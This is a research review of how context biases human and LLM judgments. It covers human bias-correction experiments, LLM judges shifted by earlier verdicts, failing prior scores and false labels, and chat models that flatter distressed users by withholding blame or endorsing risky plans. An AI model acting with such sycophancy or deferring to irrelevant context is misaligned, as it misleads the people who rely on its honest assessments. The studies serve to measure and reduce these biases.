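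The first experiment had 120 students. Without the instruction, students who read the likeable speaker's arguments supported the proposal more than those who read the dislikeable speaker's, by about half a point on a standardised scale. With the instruction, support was slightly higher among those who read the dislikeable speaker's arguments. Strong arguments raised support over weak ones by the same amount with or without the instruction, so it apparently changed only how much the speaker influenced students.

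In the second experiment, with 56 students, Petty and colleagues gave some students a reason to read carefully by saying that the exams might start the following year. Without being told to correct for bias, these students rated the proposal almost the same whoever had made it, 9.00 for the likeable speaker and 8.43 for the dislikeable one. The other students had to remember a seven-digit number and believed that the exams were ten years away. Their ratings were 12.14 and 6.00 respectively. The careful readers therefore had almost no bias to correct, and when told to correct for it anyway, they favoured the proposal more if it came from the dislikeable speaker.

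This is good evidence that a warning can create a bias, but the eight groups averaged only seven students each, too few to estimate the size of that bias well. Petty and colleagues found no sign that careful and distracted readers corrected by different amounts, but they could easily have missed a difference with groups this small.

In both experiments, students corrected more for the dislikeable speaker than for the likeable one. Similarly, Strack and colleagues found that their reminder raised Thomas's rating by 2 points after the "dishonourable" words but lowered it by only half a point after the "friendly" ones. They suggest that people assume others are fairly good to begin with, and so think that positive information has changed their opinion less. In an earlier experiment by Hatvany and Strack (1980), mock jurors who were told that incriminating evidence they had seen was invalid judged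 the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. In the 1983 mood experiments, the explanation had an effect only on people who felt bad. All of these experiments were small, but the asymmetry is less likely to be due to chance because it recurs with different methods.

People risk overcorrecting mainly when they adjust their final answer. Strack and colleagues distinguish this from recomputing the judgment, where people set the suspect information aside and judge again from what remains. A juror can recompute if there is enough other evidence. Someone with no other information can only guess how far the influence has moved the answer and shift it back by that amount.

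Awareness of a bias's source sometimes reduces the bias without reversing it. Jacoby and colleagues (1989) found that people who had read a list of unknown names were later more likely to think those names belonged to famous people. Asking them first whether they recognised each name from the list reduced these mistakes. Strack and colleagues, who found a reversal in their own experiment, suggest that people correct different kinds of judgment in different ways, which may explain the difference.

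### Willingness and capacity

Petty and colleagues also have some accidental evidence about motivation. About midway through their second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team for the second year in a row. The researchers excluded students who took part after the match from the main results and, analysing them separately, found that the instruction to correct had no effect on them. These students averaged 4.9 on an 11-point scale of how hard they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker, against 7.5 for the earlier students. They presumably knew why they disliked someone from Michigan, but thought the dislike was justified.

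A mild warning may also have little effect because most people see no need to act on it. Vaughn and Weary asked 195 students to think about the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica and then rate the weather in Indianapolis, Kansas City and Des Moines. Half first read a request to adjust their ratings if they felt that something might be influencing them unduly. The request led students who often doubted their own understanding of why things happen to correct their ratings. The least doubtful students' ratings moved slightly the other way, though not significantly. At an average level of doubt, these tendencies nearly cancelled, so someone comparing only the overall averages could have concluded that the warning did nothing.

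The evidence that correction requires mental capacity is weaker. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which sadness and anger biased people's estimates of how likely sad and infuriating events were. The bias reversed among people who put more effort into the task, perhaps because they were more aware of where the emotion came from. But the distracted students in Petty and colleagues' experiment also corrected. They may have written down the seven-digit number before they rated the proposal, which would have freed the capacity to correct.

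### Influences that survive a warning

The affect misattribution procedure is a psychological test in which people are influenced by something the experimenter has told them to ignore. In the version shown in *Affect Misattribution Paradigm* (Payne, 2007), participants see a photograph for 75 milliseconds, a blank screen for 125 milliseconds and a Chinese character for 100 milliseconds. They then press a key to say whether the character is pleasant or unpleasant. They tend to call it pleasant after a pleasant photograph and unpleasant after an unpleasant one.

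Payne, Cheng and colleagues (2005), in *An inkblot for attitudes*, found that direct warnings did not change the effect. They consider this an advantage because they use the procedure to measure attitudes that people may want to hide, such as racial prejudice. It is a clear failure of source naming, since the photograph obviously has nothing to do with the character. But participants have very little time, and the character gives them little else to base an answer on, so they can hardly judge it again without the photograph's influence.

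Researchers disagree about whether participants know the photographs influence them. Hughes and colleagues (2023) found larger effects on trials where participants said the photograph had influenced their answer. This could mean the effect depends on awareness, which would make it a poor example of misattribution. But participants might instead infer the influence afterwards, when they notice that their answer matches the photograph.

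Seven later experiments, with 2,350 participants in total, support the second explanation. The same pattern appeared when participants judged whether a photograph had influenced someone else, and even when the photograph came after the response and could not have caused it. Reports of influence are therefore poor evidence that awareness produces the effect, but this does not prove that participants are unaware of it.

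When experimenters offered people incentives to suppress the effect, the average effect became smaller but did not disappear. One group of participants reduced it to about zero, while another still showed it in full. Participants who reported trying hard to avoid the influence succeeded more often.

The affect misattribution procedure may not involve feelings at all, despite its name. Blaison, Imhoff and colleagues (2012), in *The Affect Misattribution Procedure*, found evidence of non-emotional processes in three studies. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* proposes that participants simplify the task to "Is it pleasant, yes or no?" and treat a positive photograph as a "yes" and a negative one as a "no". In three preregistered experiments, small changes to the response options removed the effect once and reversed it twice. If this account is right, a warning about feelings would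 point people to the wrong process.

Other effects that look like misattribution may also have a different cause. People are more likely to judge something as familiar when they encounter it in a positive context. Weil, Palma and Gawronski, in *Contextual Positivity-Familiarity Effects Are Unaffected by Known Moderators of Misattribution*, found that conditions known to change the strength of misattribution did not change this effect.

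Anchoring can also persist after a warning. Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that arbitrary numbers still influenced people's estimates after the experimenters had warned them about this effect. People who know a number is irrelevant still do not know what they would have estimated without seeing it, so they cannot tell how far to adjust.

### Four possible results

A source-naming test can have four results, most of which have more than one possible cause.

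| Result of naming the source | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: the effect disappears | Sad students who could blame the soundproof room | People disregarded the influence, adjusted by the right amount, or made errors that cancelled in the average |
| Reduction: a smaller effect remains | Jacoby and colleagues' unknown names | Everyone corrected too little, or only some people corrected |
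| No change | The photographs of Payne and colleagues | People missed the influence, thought it relevant, did not try to correct, or could not |
| Reversal: the effect changes direction | The reminder in the experiment by Strack and colleagues | People overestimated the influence and adjusted too far |

People can discount thoughts as well as feelings, so a bias that disappears when its source is named was not necessarily caused by a feeling. An average effect of zero can also hide two biased groups, one that ignored the information about the source and one that overcorrected for it. Experimenters need to look at the spread of individual judgments as well as the average to detect this.

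Petty and colleagues' second experiment suggests that warning people about a context that has no effect can show whether they disregard an influence or adjust for it. People who disregard the context should give the same answer as before, whereas people who adjust according to a theory of how it affects them will change their answer. Strack and colleagues suggest checking a related judgment that the warning did not mention. If people have adjusted only one answer, the original bias should still affect the others. The early evidence they cite for this prediction is an unpublished student thesis, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

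If the effect does not change, the experimenter needs to find out which condition was missing. A clearer warning might help people who overlooked the influence but would not help those who think the influence is relevant, like Gasper and Clore's anxious participants. The experiment must also be large enough to detect a partial correction.

A reversal shows that the warning had an effect, but the judgment still depends on irrelevant context. In the experiment with Thomas, the gap between the two groups was slightly larger with the reminder than without it.

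## Earlier verdicts and scores in the same context

An LLM judge's input may include earlier verdicts on the answer under review or on other items. In the experiments so far, a low earlier score for the same answer usually lowered the new one. Verdicts on other items also changed many decisions, but the direction of the change varied between models and tasks. AMEL tests accumulated verdicts most directly, but its published numbers contradict the direction of the effect stated in the paper.

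### The standard set by earlier documents

Search engine researchers had already found a similar effect in people rating how relevant documents are to a query. Scholer and colleagues (2013) reported that people who first saw documents of low relevance gave later documents higher ratings than people who started with moderately or highly relevant ones. This form of contrast is called threshold priming because the earlier documents seem to set the standard for the later ones.

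Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models for threshold priming, in which the relevance of earlier documents affects the scores given to later ones. In each batch, four or eight opening documents came before four or eight test documents that human assessors had rated 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the test documents the same and made the opening ones either all highly relevant (3) or all irrelevant (0). They ran 20 trials on each of ten topics. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5 gave the test documents an average score of 1.84 after eight irrelevant documents and 0.61 after eight highly relevant ones.

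On average, both GPT models and the smaller Llama model showed this contrast at every batch size. The larger Llama model showed it only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it gave slightly higher scores after highly relevant documents. For one topic, Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, most models showed little contrast, and it was sometimes reversed.

These models are now old, and the design doesn't isolate the cause of the effect. The model presumably scored the opening documents before the test documents, so either the opening documents or its own scores for them could have changed the standard it applied to the test documents.

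### Histories of "yes" and "no"

Temkit tested 12 models from five providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes/no questions about 63 test items, 21 each on whether code was production-ready, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. A third of the items were meant to be clearly good, a third clearly bad and a third borderline.

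Each model judged every item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers about other items in the same domain. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Ten runs of each combination produced 84,088 responses after duplicates were removed. The earlier verdicts were accurate, so a model with a history of rejections had mostly seen bad items. As with threshold priming, the effect could come from the items or the verdicts.

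Temkit grouped the results into 8,387 cells, each covering one model, one item, one kind of history and one length. In 15.3% of the cells, the most common verdict after the history differed from the one in a fresh conversation. This happened in about 29% of cells for code review, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that is evenly split on an item can easily give a different majority verdict in another ten runs. But models gave mixed verdicts in fresh conversations in only about an eighth of the cells for which Temkit measured this, so chance can't explain most of the changes.

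Temkit reports a small average effect, with an overall Cohen's d (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) of −0.17 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.21 to −0.13. GPT-4.1 Nano had the largest effect, at −0.34, and GPT-5.2 had half that. Among the Claude models, the effect fell only from −0.22 for Haiku 4.5 to −0.17 for Opus 4.6. Ten of the 12 models shifted significantly in one direction or the other. Temkit excluded the 7% of responses that contained no clear "yes" or "no". Under the most extreme assumptions about those responses, the overall d could be between −0.03 and −0.32.

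Verdicts moved more on items the model was already uncertain about. For the most uncertain items, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 for items that received the same verdict in every fresh run. The uncertain items would be hard to identify by reading them. In 79% of the cells with an item that Temkit had labelled ambiguous, the model's fresh verdicts were unanimous.

Five earlier verdicts produced about the same average shift as 50, and the correlation between history length and shift was close to zero. Temkit did not test histories of one to four turns, so the effect may begin with the first verdict. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception in a follow-up that measured the probability of "yes" as the first word of the answer. Its probability continued to change between five and 50 turns, by 0.04 after "no" histories and 0.13 after "yes" histories.

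The latest version of the study, from June 2026, adds a control. Temkit replaced the evenly split history with an equally long conversation of unrelated factual questions and repeated the code review test on two models. GPT-4.1 Nano no longer shifted significantly, and the shift in Llama 3.2 3B was about 2.5 times smaller than after earlier evaluations. Most of the effect in these two models therefore depends on the earlier turns being evaluations. Temkit has not run this control on the other ten models or the other two domains.

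### Which way did the verdicts move?

Temkit concludes that conversation history pushes models towards "no", even when the history is balanced. The study's own definition of the bias score implies something else:

bias score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a fresh conversation)

The target answer is "no" for histories that are mostly "no" or balanced, and "yes" for histories that are mostly "yes". A negative score after a mostly "no" history therefore means that the model said "no" less often than in a fresh conversation. Temkit treats it as a move towards "no", which would be correct only if the score always measured "yes" answers. This reading reverses the direction of the effect for both mostly "no" and balanced histories.

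| History | Reported mean score | Change in "yes" verdicts under the published formula | Change in "yes" verdicts under Temkit's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

The follow-up tests on code review make Temkit's interpretation very hard to defend for at least two models. In fresh conversations, the average probability that an answer began with "yes" was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. In other follow-up tests on code review, Temkit reports scores of −0.30 to −0.45. For GPT-4.1 Nano, a score of −0.30 could not be a fall in "yes", because the probability would have to drop to 0.13 − 0.30 = −0.17. It could be a fall in "no" from 0.87 to 0.57. The first-word probability would understate the share of "yes" verdicts if many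 answers opened with some other word, but Temkit also reports that every kind of history raised the probability of "yes" as the first word in both models.

Five content moderation examples are consistent with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected comments such as "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" in all ten runs in a fresh conversation, but approved them in all ten runs after ten turns that were mostly "no". Temkit lists each change as −1.00, which here means a complete switch from "no" to "yes".

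The score measures change from the fresh verdict, so a model that ignored the history would score zero. Yet Temkit describes the five examples as resistance to the history, and elsewhere attributes negative scores to the model staying close to the evidence about the item. Temkit also defines positive scores as conforming to the history, but labels negative scores as conforming in the chart that compares the models.

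The June 2026 version still contains the contradiction, so the direction is unsettled. More evidence supports the formula, but the direct evidence covers only two models. Temkit has published the responses, and counting the "yes" verdicts after each kind of history would settle the direction.

The kind of effect also depends on which reading is correct. If the formula is right, all three kinds of history made models more lenient, by about nine points on average, and rejections did so more than approvals. That would be a general shift towards "yes" combined with contrast, like threshold priming. If Temkit's interpretation is right, models mostly followed the verdicts in the history, which would be assimilation. In either case, the overall d of −0.17 is hard to interpret because it averages changes in "no" with changes in "yes". The sign doesn't affect the number of flipped verdicts or the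 finding that verdicts moved about 1.5 times as far after "no" histories as after "yes" histories. But with the sign uncertain, that finding no longer shows that negative histories pull models towards "no".

According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accepted more rubric criteria when it checked several together instead of separately, including both criteria the answer met and criteria it did not. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed less. These results are compatible with a drift towards "yes", but they are limited evidence about irrelevant context because the criteria all concerned the same answer.

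### Separating the verdicts from the items

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested prompts that ask for a verdict on each of many items. Their five main models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether social media comments were harmful, whether short student answers were correct, and how many stars a review had given. For each task, the models judged 2,000 items one at a time and then in three random arrangements of 25 items per prompt.

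Xie and Alanwar found that moving an item to a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions about harm and student answers. For comparison, they also measured the effect of trivial changes, which Temkit's flip rate does not account for. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed 4.2–8.4% of decisions, so the batch accounted for an additional 6.5–13.3 percentage points. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent, but a new batch still changed 6–15% of their decisions.

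The researchers then separated the influence of earlier verdicts from that of the other items' texts, which AMEL and the threshold priming experiment had left combined. They stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict and replaced either its earlier verdicts or the other items' texts with those from another batch. Replacing only the verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9–26%. Earlier verdicts can therefore influence a later one even when the items stay the same.

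Most of the variation between batches came from the order of the other items and the position of the item under review. This is compatible with Temkit's finding that five one-sided verdicts had the same average effect wherever they appeared in a 50-turn conversation, because a change in order can flip individual verdicts in both directions without changing the average.

For the same reason, checking a judge's accuracy can miss the problem. Xie and Alanwar compared the verdicts with human labels using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two classes. Batching changed AUROC by only −0.033 to +0.010 on harm and student answers. A developer who validated the judge this way would probably approve batching, even though at least one decision in ten depended on the batch.

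A simple model helps to explain how small shifts in scores can change so many verdicts. Suppose a judge gives each item a hidden score and answers "yes" if the score is above a cut-off. Let D be the share of the variation in these scores that comes from the context. With the cut-off at the median and D small, the proportion of verdicts that differ between two random contexts is approximately

√(2D) / π

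If the context contributes 1% of the variation in scores, about 4.5% of verdicts change, rising to about 14% if it contributes 10%. Many scores lie near the cut-off, so even a small change in score moves some of them across it.

Batching also had a systematic effect, but its direction differed between models. Gemma-4 marked 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them separately and 31% when it judged them in batches. Granite's rate fell from 59% to 43%, GLM-4's stayed at 48%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 58% to 60%. On student answers, Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 34% with batching. These results make it unlikely that earlier items push every judge towards "yes" or every judge towards "no", whichever reading of AMEL is correct.

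The task mattered as well. For star ratings, where the models agreed closely with the reviewers' real ratings, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about whether a review had at least four stars. This fits Temkit's finding that judgments of uncertain items change most.

### An earlier score for the same answer

The direction of the effect is much clearer when the earlier score belongs to the answer under review. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional work and replaced any text that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges scored the same texts in three conditions: without metadata, with a note that the text was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and the random failing score described earlier. Of the 192,000 calls,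 185,271 returned a usable score.

| Judge | Change in mean score (0–5 scale) | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The changes are relative to the condition without metadata. For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lay below zero, although two of those seven shifts were under a tenth of a point. The two increases in acceptance could be chance. The effect of a shift on acceptances depends on how many scores lie close to the pass mark of 4.0. Gemma-2-9B lost more acceptances than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1's shift was almost four times as large.

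Code review was the least affected category, with an average change of −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for each of the others, but in AMEL it was the most affected. How much a subject is affected therefore seems to depend on the test items, the rubric and the kind of context.

The design does not isolate the effect of the earlier score. For one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the note called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the note also contained the attempt number and the score. Calling the text a revision therefore had some effect alone. Every earlier score was also a failing one, so grades may have fallen because the number was low or because any sign of an earlier failure makes a judge stricter. A condition with an earlier score of 5 would help separate these explanations.

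Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that the presence of an earlier score matters more than its size. On the creative-writing text, the probability that GPT-4.1's score began with 4 rose from 0.07 to 1.00 when the metadata appeared. That probability barely varied between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. But this measure covers only the first digit, so it would not show a change from 4.0 to 4.7.

The averages fit a different explanation at least as well, in which the new score is a weighted average of the judge's own score (three quarters) and the earlier score (one quarter). For the creative-writing text, the judge's own score was 5.00 and the earlier scores averaged 2.475, which predicts 0.75 × 5.00 + 0.25 × 2.475 = 4.37. The actual average was 4.36. For a summarisation text, the same calculation predicts 3.80, and the actual average was 3.82. On that text, each additional point in the earlier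 score raised the new score by 0.27, also close to a quarter. Two texts and one judge can't establish such a rule, and the larger Llama models barely reacted to the earlier scores. But because this explanation fits the averages so closely, the evidence for an effect that doesn't depend on the size of the earlier score is weak.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 samples from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labelled each sample compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it did. For the 219 samples the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a false label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 samples it had judged correctly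 without one. Earlier judgments can thus affect categories as well as numbers. Instructions to ignore the metadata or to reason step by step had mixed results, which a later section examines.

### When an earlier score deserves weight

Some movement towards an earlier score can be reasonable, since the judges could not know that the scores were random. If two equally reliable graders assess the same answer, the average of their scores is usually more accurate than either score alone. An average gives the earlier score half the weight, so a weight of a quarter is modest by comparison.

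The company's data also support this defence. Without seeing the old labels, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 48 of the 222 cases the classifier got wrong and 167 of the 219 it got right. That is 215 out of 441, or 48.8%, slightly below the classifier's 49.7%. The old labels were about as reliable as the new judge, so it would have been reasonable for a judge given this information to take them into account.

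Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied only wrong labels, so they measured the harm from following an earlier error but not the benefit of following a correct judgment. If GPT-4.1 had seen the classifier's real labels, it would have corrected 23 fewer of the classifier's 222 errors. It would have made up for this if the correct labels had helped it with 23 of the 52 other samples that it misjudged without labels. Nobody tested whether they would, so the experiment does not show that hiding the labels would make the whole system more accurate.

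The defence fails for the revision process that the main experiment imitates. Accepted answers leave that process, so every answer that returns comes with an earlier failing score. If the judge gives this score any weight, a revised answer has to be better than a first submission to pass the same 4.0 mark. If every answer is supposed to meet the same standard, the downward shift is an error, even if the earlier score was accurate when the judge gave it.

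Giving weight to the earlier score is also a problem when the pipeline combines the two scores, because the earlier score then counts twice. Suppose one grader gives an answer 2 and a second, working independently, would give it 4, for an average of 3. If the second grader is shown the first score and gives it a quarter of the weight, the second score becomes 3.5 and the average falls to 2.75. The two scores are also closer together than independent scores would have been, which could make the grade seem more certain than it is.

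### Other agents' answers

Judges of multi-agent systems, in which several models discuss a task, may see the discussion as well as the final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had a model answer a question, read six simulated responses from named people, and answer again. Six judges then rated the accuracy of the final answer on a five-point scale, once with the six responses visible and once without them.

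The direction of the effect depended on the judge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no change. Averaging across these judges could hide most of the effect.

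A higher rating beside six wrong responses has at least two possible explanations. The answer may have looked good by comparison (contrast), or it may have repeated the wrong claim and gained support from the six people who agreed with it. Guerra and colleagues' results can't distinguish the two because their statistical model did not include agreement between the answer and the responses. The judges also had limited knowledge of their own to rely on. The four open-weight judges gave known correct answers an average of 3.91 and known wrong answers 2.32 when they weren't shown the correct answer, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they were.

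## Emotional tone and its effect on model judgments

When a language model judges code, the programmer might mention sad news about their dog in a code comment, in the request for an opinion, or earlier in a conversation about something else. Researchers have studied all three as emotional influence, but only the third tests incidental affect, which is emotion unrelated to the judgment. A code comment changes the item under review, and a sad request gives the judge information about the person who will read its answer.

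Most experiments have placed the emotion in the item being judged or in the user's request. Some small models changed their ratings considerably when the item contained emotional words, and most chat models were less critical of distressed users. The closest test of emotion unrelated to the task used a gambling game, and the average effect was not significant. No published experiment appears to have put an unrelated emotional conversation before a grading task.

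### Emotion in the text under judgment

One version of this problem is sentiment bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge that prefers a warm answer to a blunt one with the same facts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for 12 biases, including sentiment bias, and finds that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several of them.

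Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, studied moral judgments rather than answer quality. They took 4,678 morally disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used GPT-5.1 to add a positive emotion to one copy of each situation and a negative emotion to another. For example, a post about buying a puppy from a breeder began "Feeling joy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Four people did the same for 100 of the situations.

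| Rater | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Human average | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

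Saim and Jiang's headline figures, +1.21 and −1.15, both come from one small model, Qwen-3-8B. The gap in the last column is more informative than either change alone, because both emotional versions add a phrase, and adding any phrase might alter a rating. By this measure, whether the emotion was positive or negative made little difference to Gemini-3-Flash's ratings. The averages also hide some large individual changes. With negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B's rating changed by at least three points in over 20% of cases.

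The rating prompt probably inflated these shifts. It showed the model all three versions together and, although it asked for independent ratings, told the model to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". The model also had to write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. These instructions implied that emotion made a difference. The students in the 1983 mood experiments, by contrast, did not know that the researchers were studying how mood affected their ratings.

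The human comparison is also limited because the four people disagreed too much to establish how humans in general respond. Only one followed the pattern of most models, giving higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ratings for negative ones. Another rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals. The models were told to consider the change. If the people were not, that instruction could explain part of the difference between their ratings and the models'. The average shifts for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were no larger than the human ones.

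A more basic problem is that the added emotion may be relevant. One of the four sentence templates began "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive. A parent who takes away a teenager's internet access out of anger is arguably doing something worse than one who does it out of compassion. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it substantially raised the models' ratings and also raised those of all four people. Someone who feels remorse recognises that they may have done wrong, which a moral judge could reasonably consider. Relief tended to lower the models' ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected trouble.

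Saim and Jiang's second experiment comes closer to showing an error. It used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in sets of four that differ by a few words. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a set received the same emotion, so the reasonable ones should usually still have scored higher. In 3% to 20% of the sets, depending on the model and the emotion, the order reversed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B had the highest reversal rates, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were at 3% or 4%. Some reversals may be ordinary instability, since the experiment did not measure how often a harmless rewording would reverse the order.

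In the Reddit data, these shifts were about as large for situations most people agree on as for disputed ones. Unlike the shifts in Temkit's experiment, they do not seem to depend on a case being borderline.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) has models play jurors who read a defendant's statement and judge how severe the case is, a setting where the relevance of emotion is contested. In a modest majority of models, greater emotional contagion from the statement was associated with lower judged severity. The match between the defendant's background and the juror's ideology had a more consistent effect than either emotion or remorse, so a test that changed only the statement's tone would miss it.

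### A distressed user asks for an opinion

The user's emotion can vary while the item being judged stays the same. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, used 200 posts from the same Reddit forum and 400 from another where people share unpopular opinions. Seven models first evaluated each post, which was attributed to an unnamed narrator or an anonymous author. Each model answered five versions of the request for each post, and the majority verdict counted as its independent evaluation. In a separate test, the model received the same post as an ordinary message from a user, with no request to evaluate it.

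Models that had blamed the narrator often did not blame the user. This happened with 27.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's critical judgments and 46.3% of Llama-3.3-70B's. The opposite change was rare, although few posts could have shown it. Llama had cleared the narrator in only 25 of the 200 posts, and it blamed the user in one of those.

Li and colleagues then added a description of the user's recent mood to the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. On average, loneliness raised the rate of withheld judgments by a further 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. The increases were largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17 to 25 points, and smallest for Llama and Claude. Joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, so negative feeling can't explain the whole change. Any personal detail about the user might make a model more likely to withhold judgment.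 Adding an unemotional detail, such as the houseplant memory described earlier, would have tested this.

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, controlled for the length of the conversation. They invented three users, each about to make a risky decision. The first planned to quit an office job to write full time, and had about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. The second wanted to borrow money for a three-month-old online shop, and the third wanted to emigrate without a concrete plan.

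In the "cold" condition, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the neutral condition, the user spread the same facts over several messages, and in the distressed condition, those messages also expressed burnout, loneliness and desperation. In all three conditions, the user then asked the model to approve the plan and, after its reply, insisted on hearing that everything would be fine. Running each combination six times with six models produced 324 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how strongly the replies endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100.

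The average score was 12.2 in the cold condition, 18.6 in the neutral condition and 31.5 in the distressed condition. The 12.9-point rise from neutral to distressed was significant, but the difference between cold and neutral was not (p = 0.083).

| Model | Neutral user | Distressed user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
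| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

All the increases were significant, but the small decrease for Claude Opus 4.8 was not. The more expensive models were not reliably safer. In the first round of data collection, technical faults truncated or emptied replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which made both models seem unaffected by distress. Half of Gemini's faulty replies were no longer than 46 characters. The effect appeared once Shin and colleagues fixed the settings and repeated the conversations.

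The result comes from only three scenarios, so it is uncertain how far it generalises. A language model also scored the replies, and replies to distressed people tend to contain emotional language, so sentiment bias in the judge could contribute to the effect. With a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was similar (13.9 points), but that judge might share the bias. Two people who scored 72 of the replies ranked them in roughly the same order as the first judge (a correlation of 0.70), but gave scores about 24 points higher. Shin and colleagues did not re-estimate the effect of distress from this sample.

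The distressed messages also contained information that could affect the right advice. The would-be writer described burnout and said writing was the only time they could breathe. Someone whose job is harming their health has a stronger reason to leave it, but perhaps also a stronger reason not to make a drastic decision right away. Shin and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 treated signs of vulnerability as a reason for more caution, so its advice apparently reflected the second reason.

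### Tact or a changed judgment

A model may go easier on a distressed user because its assessment has changed, or because its assessment is the same but it words its response more gently. A person might likewise tell a grieving friend that their code "has potential" but still give it 2 out of 5 on an anonymous form. The difference matters for LLM judges because their grades usually go to a program or a developer, so they don't need to be softened to protect anyone's feelings.

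Li and colleagues' results on unpopular opinions mostly suggest that the models were being tactful. The labels for these posts included "neither agree nor disagree", and models mainly moved towards that label when the user was in a negative mood. User anger raised the rate at which GPT-4o switched from disagreement to neutrality by 63.2 percentage points. Changes from disagreement to agreement were rare or absent. The neutral replies often avoided the user's claim by restating it, sympathising or discussing a harmless side issue. GPT-5 also changed the subject by asking questions.

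The results on personal conflicts are harder to interpret because the researchers used only two labels, one for replies that implied the user had acted wrongly and one for replies that did not. A sympathetic reply that did not mention blame therefore counted as clearing the user. Since the user had not asked for a verdict, the absence of one is weak evidence that the model's judgment had changed.

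Tone and stance also changed somewhat independently. Models showed more empathy in all 49 combinations of model and mood, and hedged significantly more in 35 of them. In some replies, the wording became softer while the model's position stayed the same. Tact explains less well why models that had partly agreed with an opinion were more likely to endorse it completely when users were in a positive mood. This could also be politeness, but the models were voicing agreement rather than only withholding disagreement.

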